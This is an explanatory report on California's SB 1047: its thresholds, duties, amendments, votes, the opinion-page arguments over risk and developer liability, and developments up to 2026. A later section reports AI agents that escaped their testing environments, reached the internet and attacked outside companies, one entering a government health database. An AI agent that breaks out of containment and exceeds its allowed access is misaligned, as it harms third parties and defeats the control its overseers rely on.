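# The opinion-page debate over California's AI safety bill SB 1047

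## What would SB 1047 have required, and how did it reach the opinion pages?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. For about two months before the veto, scientists, lawyers, lobbyists and editorial boards argued over it in newspapers and magazines, while the text was still changing.

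AI models like those SB 1047 addressed get their abilities from training, in which the developer feeds a model huge amounts of data and a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the output is useful. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Nobody can predict exactly what such a model will be able to do before it is trained, but the developer knows roughly how much computing the training will take and what it will cost. The bill used those two figures to define which models it covered.

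### From the alarm of 2023 to a bill

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The signers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

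The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, quotes both texts as reasons for the state to act. The group behind the extinction statement also had a more direct link to the bill, because its political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was one of three sponsors. The other two were Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that promote it, and its author is a legislator, in this case Wiener. He had already floated the idea in September 2023 with an outline bill, SB 294.

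The bill responded to the fears of 2023 but did not include the moratorium proposed that year. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) came closest with a clause that required a developer not to start training a model if an unreasonable risk remained that the model, on its own or used by someone, could cause a catastrophe. The final text has no such clause. It restricts what a developer may do with a dangerous model after training it.

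### What the final text required

Press accounts disagree on several details, especially the penalties, so the provisions described here come from the text both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

Until 2027, the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further to change what it does, became the developer of a new covered model, with the same duties, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state body called the Government Operations Agency would reset the two computing thresholds every year, but it could not change the dollar thresholds, which were adjusted only for inflation.

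These thresholds were high for 2024. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill. By that estimate, the bill would have covered no existing model.

The developer's duties extended to "derivatives" of a covered model, but the definition left a gap. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software or altered by means other than fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy counted only if the fine-tuning stayed within the computing threshold and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 as neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. Yet cheap fine-tuning can matter a good deal. The committee's analysis cites OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training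 examples. Had the bill become law, a court might have closed the gap, since harm done with the cheap copy could still be harm that the original model "materially enabled", and courts would have had to construe the bill liberally.

The catastrophes that the bill addressed go under the name "critical harm". The California Legislature listed four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
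- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

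The text did not define "mass casualties", and the last item was open-ended, but three exclusions limited which harms counted. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, if the model was only part of a larger piece of software and did not materially contribute to the harm, or if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable the harm.

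The bill would have required the developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse and to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would apply, when it would shut the model down, and how it might change the protocol. It had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a copy, redacting only trade secrets, confidential information and anything that would endanger the public.

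Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would also have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

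"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. It requires the precautions a sensible person would take in the circumstances, not a guarantee of safety. The bill named four things for a court to weigh, none of them decisive alone: the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company investigated the risks.

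The shutdown requirement drew more criticism than any other provision. It would have required a developer to be able to promptly stop the training of a covered model, and to stop the model and its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them. When using this power, the developer would have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Opponents and the press called the requirement a "kill switch", a phrase also used in an official analysis from 2 April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which describes the duty as "a full shutdown or a 'kill switch.'" The words "controlled by a developer" limited how the duty applied to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a developer does not control a copy on a stranger's computer. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) likewise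 concluded in August that the duty exempted most open-source models. The institute was campaigning for the bill, but the final wording supports this reading.

The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, assess whether those customers planned to train one, and be able to shut off the machines they were using.

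From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the audit report, again with redactions. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, with the first due within 30 days of a model's release. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the attorney general within 72 hours.

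The bill's whistleblower protections were broader than its other provisions. An employee could give the attorney general or the state labor commissioner evidence that the company was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports about a model's risk were protected even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the company had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors, corporate officers, and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Companies could not forbid such reports by contract or punish people for making them, and they had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Assembly committee's analysis opens with a letter from that June in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the right to warn the public.

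The attorney general would have enforced the bill and could have sued for damages, punitive damages and injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it). Developers could have been fined only for violations from 2026 on that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Those fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the bill's threshold. Cluster operators and auditors would have faced much smaller fines, starting at $50,000. People who suffered harm would have kept any right to sue they had under existing law.

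Last, the bill called for a 14-member consortium to draw up a plan by January 2026 for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would give researchers and others access to computing power. The cluster would be housed at the University of California if possible. The bill did not provide for building it, and even the plan depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget.

### Ten amendments and three floor votes

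The legislature amended the bill ten times between introduction and passage. BillSponsor's legislative record, *California Senate Bill 1047*, dates the amended texts to 20 March, 8 April, 16 April, 30 April, 16 May, 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The June and August amendments matter most for the public argument.

According to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, lawmakers in June focused the bill on very large models, clarified who was liable for derivative ones and addressed open-source objections to the shutdown duty. The February text had no dollar threshold, and it also covered models of "similar performance" to those above the computing threshold. By 5 June, the bill included the $100 million condition. The 20 June text dropped a much-criticized exemption for which developers had to certify a model as harmless before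 training it.

Wiener announced the August changes on 15 August, the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill. Nathan Calvin described each one in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was a lawyer for one of the sponsors, so his account is sympathetic to the bill, but the final text matches it on the points in the table.

| Point | 7 February | 20 June | August (announced 15 August, printed 19 August) |
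|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury | Developer certifies a model's safety under penalty of perjury | Perjury penalty still in place | Penalty removed; a "statement of compliance" replaces the certificate |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Frontier Model Division (a new regulator) | Part of the Department of Technology | Part of the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | Abolished; the agency takes over its main tasks, under a nine-member board |
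| Suits before harm occurs | Fines possible without harm; injunctions only after harm or imminent risk | The same | Fines only after harm or imminent risk; injunctions under ordinary California law |
| Fine-tuning | No threshold; the original developer's duties extend to modified copies | A new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million |
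| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives on machines in a person's custody, control or possession | The model, and derivatives that the developer controls | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls (the limit on models came between 20 June and 22 August) |

Under the August text (see the row on suits), the attorney general could no longer fine a company for a harmless breach of the rules but could still go to court to stop a dangerous one before it caused harm. The usual summary, that the attorney general could no longer sue before harm occurred, is therefore too simple. The February text had allowed fines without harm but tied injunctions to harm or an imminent threat, and the August text roughly reversed this. Calvin explained that injunctions now followed existing state law, which requires a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. That is a high bar, but an injury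 can be threatened before it happens.

The perjury change was also smaller than it sounds. It removed a new criminal liability, but civil penalties for false statements to the state remained, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

SB 1047 passed its three Senate committees without a vote against, and the full Senate passed it by 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. (Some press reports give the Assembly vote as 41–9, which may be an incomplete count. The official action reproduced by BillSponsor gives 48–16, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* also lists 48 votes in favour.) The bill reached Newsom on 9 September.

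Votes against SB 1047 in the Senate rose from one to nine over the summer, even though the bill's author was making concessions. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported on 16 August that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly. But by then the opposition had become public and organized. In June, the Assembly committee's staff were already complaining of "commentary, consternation, and misconception", and they took the unusual step of telling the open-source community that it could "rest easy".

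### The articles

Newspapers print three kinds of opinion. An editorial is unsigned and states the position of the publication's editorial board. An op-ed is a signed article by an outside contributor, often an expert or someone with a stake in the matter. It represents only its author's views, so one magazine can run op-eds on both sides of a bill, as Fortune did with SB 1047. A column is written by someone who regularly publishes opinion in the same outlet.

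An article's publication date shows which version of the bill its author could have read. Anyone who published before 15 August had the 3 July text. From 15 August, writers could know what Wiener had conceded, but the exact wording did not appear until the 19th. The text did not change again after 22 August.

The main pieces of August included these:

- **6 August:** Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, op-ed in Fortune, against the bill. The next day the Assembly Appropriations Committee set the bill aside for its decision on the 15th.
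- **Mid-August:** Yoshua Bengio, op-ed in Fortune, for the bill.
- **Mid-August:** Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, in The Nation, against the industry's campaign.
- **Late August:** the Los Angeles Times editorial board, for the bill.
- **Late August:** Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, op-ed in Time, against the bill.
- **30 August:** Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, in The Nation, for the bill. Both houses had passed it by then, and the only reader who could still stop it was Newsom.

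## Was the danger real enough to legislate on?

The Los Angeles Times editorial board thought the danger was real enough to legislate on. In *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (22 August 2024), the board called SB 1047 an important first step and warned that someone might use a powerful model to shut down the power grid, develop biological weapons or carry out a major cyberattack. It did not estimate how likely any of this was or give an example of a model that had come close. It relied on the people who were worried, especially those who had asked for a pause in 2023 and the "so-called godfathers of AI" who had written to Newsom in support of the bill. In that letter, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned of severe risks from "the next generation of AI" if companies developed it without enough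 care.

The board's argument was about timing. It wrote that lawmakers were still catching up on data privacy and social media, and asked whether anyone could contain a technology once it was out. The comparison is good evidence that legislatures often act only after an industry is strong enough to resist them, but it is weaker evidence about AI. By 2024 few people doubted that social media did some harm, whereas the dispute over SB 1047 was about whether the harm it was meant to prevent would ever come. If that harm did come, though, it might come all at once, as a blackout does, leaving lawmakers no chance to catch up.

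Many critics wanted the legislature to deal first with harms that AI was already causing. Eight members of Congress had just made this point to Newsom, citing election deepfakes and revenge porn. The board answered that plenty of good bills dealt with such misuse, but that they did not remove the need to prevent worse things later. Wiener (2024) had given the same answer in more detail on 11 August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He explained that Congress often bundles proposals on one subject into a single package, while the California legislature usually considers them one at a time. He listed nine other California bills, on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions. The session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still pending. He added that some of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 opposed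 some or all of those bills too.

That reply is hard to rebut, at least for California, where the legislature had 30 AI bills in progress and had not let one of them take up all its attention. *Risk Assessment*, a later article in The New Republic, also pointed out that California already has laws against deceptive AI in elections, nonconsensual deepfakes and discrimination in employment.

### Waiting for evidence

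Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, argued against the bill in a letter to Wiener on 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but argued that SB 1047 went further than the science supported. She wrote that nobody had standard tests that could show with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. If she was right, a company might test a dangerous model, find nothing and release it, or hold back a harmless one. She also saw little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties or weapons, but ample evidence of misinformation and discrimination.

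Twelve days later she and another California Democrat, Anna Eshoo, wrote to the speaker of the Assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) called AI safety an unsolved technical problem and said researchers disagreed even about definitions. To show how unsettled the field was, they cited a paper which argued that the apparently sudden new abilities of language models were a mirage. That paper is much more relevant to whether dangerous abilities would arrive without warning than to whether they would arrive at all.

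Lofgren and Eshoo's most practical suggestion was to control the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This works even if the danger is real, because someone with perfect instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials and equipment. It also avoids a weakness of state law, which cannot stop a developer elsewhere from putting a model on the internet. But it does nothing about cyberattacks, which need little more than a computer, and the two members of Congress suggested no comparable control for those.

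Wiener answered the concern about missing tests by arguing that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never act. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology had already published a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a position between him and Lofgren. In its letter to Newsom of 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described a "genuinely difficult dilemma" in which the speed of AI progress makes regulation urgent but also means that the methods for making AI safe are still research problems. The company proposed requiring developers to have a safety plan and be honest about it, but leaving the contents mostly to them.

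One can accept that the risk was unproven and still favour much of SB 1047, since requiring companies to test their models is a way of finding out how real the risk is. Lofgren's objection has more force against the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because companies would have had to act on test results that nobody yet knew how to interpret.

Opponents also objected that the bill regulated models that did not yet exist. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, complained in *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership* that lawmakers were putting "the cart before the horse" with a technology in its infancy. On this view, nobody can write sensible safeguards for a model whose abilities are unknown, and a bad rule could shape the model before anyone has seen it. Bengio and his co-signers drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, because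 the next generation of models frightened them. A rule for future models places little burden on companies until one sets out to build such a model, but a rule passed afterwards may come too late.

NetChoice (2024) and seven other business and policy groups made the bluntest version of this argument in a joint letter asking Newsom for a veto. They called the harms "entirely theoretical" and observed that nobody had misused a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) to cause mass casualties. This was true but proved little, since one would expect no such cases whether the danger was imaginary or three years away.

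The groups then cited a study as showing that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity" because they cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. But a harm did not have to threaten humanity's existence to fall under SB 1047. Someone who wants to attack a power station already has the motive and needs only the skill from the model.

### "Hypothetical", "doomsday" and red laser eyes

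Lofgren, the eight members of Congress and NetChoice all called the risks "hypothetical". The word can carry three different claims:

- The risk is unreal: AI will not do these things, so any law against them is wasted effort.
- The risk is unproven: AI might do them, but lawmakers should wait for evidence.
- The risk is less urgent: AI may well do them someday, but it is doing other harm now.

Lofgren combined two objections when she wrote that the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones. In calling the risks hypothetical, she was saying that the evidence was missing, while her complaint about what the bill ignored concerned its priorities. The word "existential" makes both points sound stronger than they are, because it suggests human extinction, and the bill's threshold was far lower. Wiener objected to this, replying that whatever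 one thought of "Terminator" scenarios, the bill was about new pathogens and attacks on the grid or the banks.

Each claim needs a different answer. Wiener's list of other bills answers the complaint about priorities but doesn't show that a model can help make a pathogen. Shortly after the veto, Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, concluded that the two sides mostly shared aims but disagreed about how likely and imminent the harms were. They asked opponents of regulation to be explicit about both in future.

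In August 2024, *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, attacked the movement behind the bill as rich, well connected and driven by a "doomsday prediction" of human extinction. The article never mentions biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or the $500 million threshold. Its evidence that the fears had collapsed was mostly political. It cited a friendlier Republican platform, a Senate plan to invest in AI, and the economist Tyler Cowen's verdict that "AI safety is dead". These show that politicians had become more optimistic, but they are poor evidence of what a model can do. The article also quotes the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who said that seeing "an actual bill like this" seemed like "science fiction" and wanted a narrower bill on near-term harms.

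After the veto, Greenhut wrote in *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, in The American Spectator, that the attempt to stop a catastrophe was "rather far-fetched", and he contrasted likely problems with "neurotic fears from science fiction". To support this, he quoted Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in Congress with a graduate degree in AI, who had written that the real risks were deepfakes, government surveillance and foreign propaganda "rather than an army of robots with red laser eyes".

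Obernolte's sentence comes from *The Role of Congress in Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a general article in the Ripon Forum, a Republican policy magazine, and was not about SB 1047. Obernolte (2023), in *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, had already used the robot image on 16 May 2023, almost nine months before Wiener introduced the bill, and according to the Press Herald he has said it "many times". It was a fair reply in 2023 to people who pictured AI as a film villain, but when applied to SB 1047 it rebuts a claim the bill did not make.

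Obernolte's position has since shifted. In July 2026 his office announced a federal bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill includes independent audits and incident reports for the largest developers, and he said it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk". This need not contradict what he wrote in 2023, when he ranked extinction below other dangers and did not discuss attacks on infrastructure, but it makes him harder to cite in support of the view that catastrophe is far-fetched.

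### Biology: better models, clumsy novices

Anthropic's letter told Newsom that the company's work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts pointed to the potential for serious misuse in "as little as 1-3 years", meaning between August 2025 and August 2027. Later events can test this forecast, but it was about what models would be able to do, so the absence of a disaster does not refute it. Anthropic had an interest in making its products sound powerful, although it was also telling the governor that a law to regulate it would probably do more good than harm.

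The developers' own findings on biological risk came early. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies had failed to show that their models were safe, which is weaker evidence of danger than showing that they were dangerous.

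One experiment has measured how AI affects people's work at a laboratory bench. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted a series of tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 76 of them the internet without AI, and the other 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or gave them a protocol, and they had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory.

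The researchers had chosen their main test in advance, which was whether someone could complete three core tasks: grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI therefore gave no detectable help on this test.

However, Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect. They had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without, but hardly anyone in either group finished. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further before they failed. More of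 them than of the others completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. For example, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The trial still weakens one argument that supporters made in 2024. Wiener had quoted an expert who, after testing a model, said that such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. By 2025 the leading models were beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge. Yet the models often gave the novices wrong DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model. Much of the skill seems to be manual and visual, which makes it hard to learn from a chatbot.

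"Unproven" therefore remains a fair description for beginners using the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial's result as a worst-case estimate, since later models may be better and users may learn to get more out of them. Trained biologists might also gain more than novices because they can spot a wrong answer. But the trial left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and a real attacker would have to do both.

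### Hacking: the fear that came true first

By contrast, Anthropic's forecast about cyberattacks was about right. *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a summary of a Financial Times analysis in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because it was so effective at finding security flaws. In August, American researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to find flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. Some of those flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. The Mythos restriction came 20 months after Anthropic's forecast, and the PHP findings came two years after it.

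In several incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked outside websites and companies, as reported in CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. In one case, an OpenAI agent undergoing an internal evaluation got into the database of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and obtained non-public records. HuffPost Greece (2026) called this the first known AI hack of a government network.

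Criminals have also used AI agents. The same article cites a Reuters investigation of a Chinese-speaking hacker who, from late September 2026, used agents to target more than 1,200 websites and break into those of over 100 companies. The agents ran on DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code. A security researcher who watched the campaign estimated that its computing cost was about $5,000, or $50 for each company breached. Several of the break-ins were shallow. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the agents had reached only a secondary page of product instructions, and the tractor maker Deere found no sign that anyone had seen sensitive data. Still, a lone hacker had attacked on a scale that would once have taken a team. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, described hackers as turning into "AI agent babysitters".

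AI's role in the rise of cyber extortion is easily overstated. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, counted about 1,500 cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. The rise began well before AI agents could hack anything, and Adevărul reports that none of the cases the company analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks that talk of catastrophes caused by autonomous AI distracts people from the criminals and governments that already use AI as a tool.

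Lee's complaint sounds like the one opponents of SB 1047 made in 2024, that a far-off disaster was drawing attention from present harm. But the present harm has changed. Lofgren's examples were misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes, while Lee and his colleagues are worried about hospitals, power stations and water systems, which are close to what the Los Angeles Times board named in its editorial. Sabin (2026) reported in August that AI was making basic utilities easier to attack. Nobody can now reasonably claim that the danger of cyberattacks is unreal, and it remains unproven only at the largest scale.

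The 2026 incidents also differed from what either side had emphasized. The board wrote about people who abuse AI, and Wiener played down the "Terminator" kind of risk to make his bill sound sensible. But the most alarming incidents involved agents that went where their developers had not meant them to go. The bill's text covered such behaviour better than its advocates' speeches did, because its definition of critical harm included serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight.

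### Has anything met the bill's own definition?

By November 2026 no known event had clearly caused a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it. Nobody is known to have used AI to make a weapon that killed large numbers of people. The agents that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic may have done things that would be crimes if a person did them, but no report puts the damage anywhere near $500 million. Hackers have compromised the control systems of American water companies and attacked freezers in European supermarkets, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, another summary of the Financial Times analysis. The experts in that analysis warn of future deaths.

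Antena 3's list of the year's hacks includes one case that might qualify, the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which is more than twelve times the bill's threshold. But the theft would count only if a model large enough for the bill to cover had carried it out with limited human oversight, or had otherwise caused or materially enabled it in one of the ways the bill specified. The list does not connect the theft to any model.

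The bill set a very high threshold for critical harm, but it also set a lower one for an "artificial intelligence safety incident", which it defined as an event that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, and a critical failure of the controls on it. An agent that breaks out of a test and hacks a government database plausibly fits both. If the model was big enough for the bill to cover, the developer would have had to report the break-in to the attorney general.

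California's current law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, is narrower. According to CalMatters, it requires reports only of incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already occurred. Advocates of stricter rules want the requirement to also cover break-ins like those of 2026.

It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-ins. The bill banned using or releasing a dangerous model, but the ban exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and the agents escaped during tests. The developer's other duties, such as securing the model, would still have applied.

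## Should developers answer for harm done with their models?

On 28 August, the day the Assembly passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as a set of safeguards against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and automated crime. The next day Andrew Ng, in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), introduced it as a bill "that would impose liability on AI developers". Both descriptions were fair, since Wiener's office was describing the bill's purpose and Ng its consequences for a company. But the first leads readers to ask whether the catastrophes are likely, and the second whether a company should pay for what a stranger does with its product.

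Business groups had been making the liability argument since the spring. On 2 April, the Senate Judiciary Committee summarized the bill as a requirement to adopt safeguards and policies to prevent critical harms. A day later CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected to "excessively harsh penalties, including potentially criminal liability".

Wiener's concessions to the industry then made liability, which the industry was complaining about, more prominent in the bill. The August amendments added the negligence standard of reasonable care and tied fines to harm or an imminent threat of it. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a podcast for the legal site Lawfare, traced part of this change to Anthropic, which wanted companies to be liable for harm rather than for small breaches of procedure. The speakers were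 two law professors, Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier, and Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had criticized the bill. Rozenshtein described the bill's core as a kind of negligence or product liability law, written into statute, that the state could enforce even before anyone was hurt.

### The blender and the motor

Ng argued that legislators should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone, because the benefit or harm almost always comes from the particular application. He reasoned that the same model can go into a medical device, a social media feed, a chatbot or a political deepfake, and that the company that built the model does not decide which.

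He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He wrote that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor. A motor manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will ever build a bomb with its product, he argued, so a law that made it liable for the bomb would put it in an impossible position. He made the same argument about a computer maker whose customer hacks into a bank and a pencil maker whose customer writes illegal speech. His examples of good regulation were the Defiance Act, a bill against nonconsensual deepfake pornography that had passed the US Senate unanimously in July, and the Federal Trade Commission's action against fake product reviews.

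Ng's comparison of AI models to motors works for most uses of AI. If a police department predicts crime from biased records, the department is responsible for the records and for the decision to rely on them, and a rule for police departments will do more good than a rule for model makers. American product law also treats component makers roughly as Ng wanted, so the maker of a sound motor is not usually liable for a badly designed blender.

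But the law can regulate a blender through the company that builds it around the motor. There is no comparable company between a model and a person who uses it to attack a power station. In that case the application is the crime itself, so the only person left to regulate has already decided to break the law.

The Los Angeles Times had published two op-eds on this point three weeks earlier, on 8 August, one by Simon Last and one by Lekas. Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, supported the bill. He answered the call to regulate only harmful uses by pointing out that cyberattacks and bioweapons are already illegal. He argued that existing law lacked a way to prevent the harm, and he compared the bill's tests to those that makers of cars, airplanes and prescription drugs already carry out. He also thought that safety rules for the underlying models would spare start-ups like his,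 which build products on them.

Cars are a good test of Ng's principle, because they too are general-purpose machines and drivers cause most crashes. Yet American courts have long held carmakers responsible for designs that make a foreseeable crash worse, such as a badly placed fuel tank. Carmakers control those design decisions even though they can't choose who drives.

Ng's examples also leave out how much the product contributes to the harm. A bomb maker can use almost any motor, and someone writing something illegal can use another pencil. The final text of SB 1047 excluded harms that the developer's own conduct did not cause or materially enable. Calvin, the lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, explained that a developer would not be responsible if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Under that rule, a pencil maker would not be liable. Whether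 an AI developer would be liable depends on how replaceable its model is, and the evidence so far differs by field. The models of mid-2025 gave novices in a biology laboratory no clear advantage, while the agents of 2026 let one hacker do what had once taken a team.

The agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped from tests and attacked outside companies raise another difficulty for Ng. No customer had chosen a harmful application, and the only application was the developer's own experiment.

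Opponents of SB 1047 also disagreed about what should replace it. Ball feared that the government would write separate AI rules for dentistry, construction and plumbing. He cited a 2023 order by Newsom that asks would-be state contractors to list their relevant uses of generative AI, and compared this to asking someone to list all the ways they use computers. He preferred to start from existing law and add a statute only where experience shows a gap, as it has with malicious deepfakes. Rozenshtein replied that rules for each sector were the only realistic future. A lawyer who uses AI to write a brief, for example, already has a duty not to cite invented cases. Either approach would probably work for professional uses such as dentistry, but neither adds much protection against someone who wants to cause a citywide blackout.

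### Guns, profits and imperfect laws

Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, took the opposite side from Ng in *California's AI safety bill is under fire*, published in the Los Angeles Times on 19 September, when the bill awaited only Newsom's decision. Lin wrote that AI companies wanted the people who build applications on their models to bear full responsibility for the risks. He pointed to recent court cases suggesting that parents who put guns in their children's hands bear some legal responsibility for what happens next, and asked why the law should treat AI companies any differently.

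Lin's comparison to parents whose child commits a shooting is a good argument that someone other than the person who does the harm can share the blame. But parents know their child, may notice warning signs and can lock the gun away, while a company that publishes a model's weights knows nothing about the people who download them. The comparison fits better when the company runs the model on its own computers and can see what customers ask it to do.

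An AI developer also resembles a gun manufacturer more than a parent, but since 2005 a federal statute has shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products. Congress had to pass a law to give gun makers that protection, and no such law protects AI developers.

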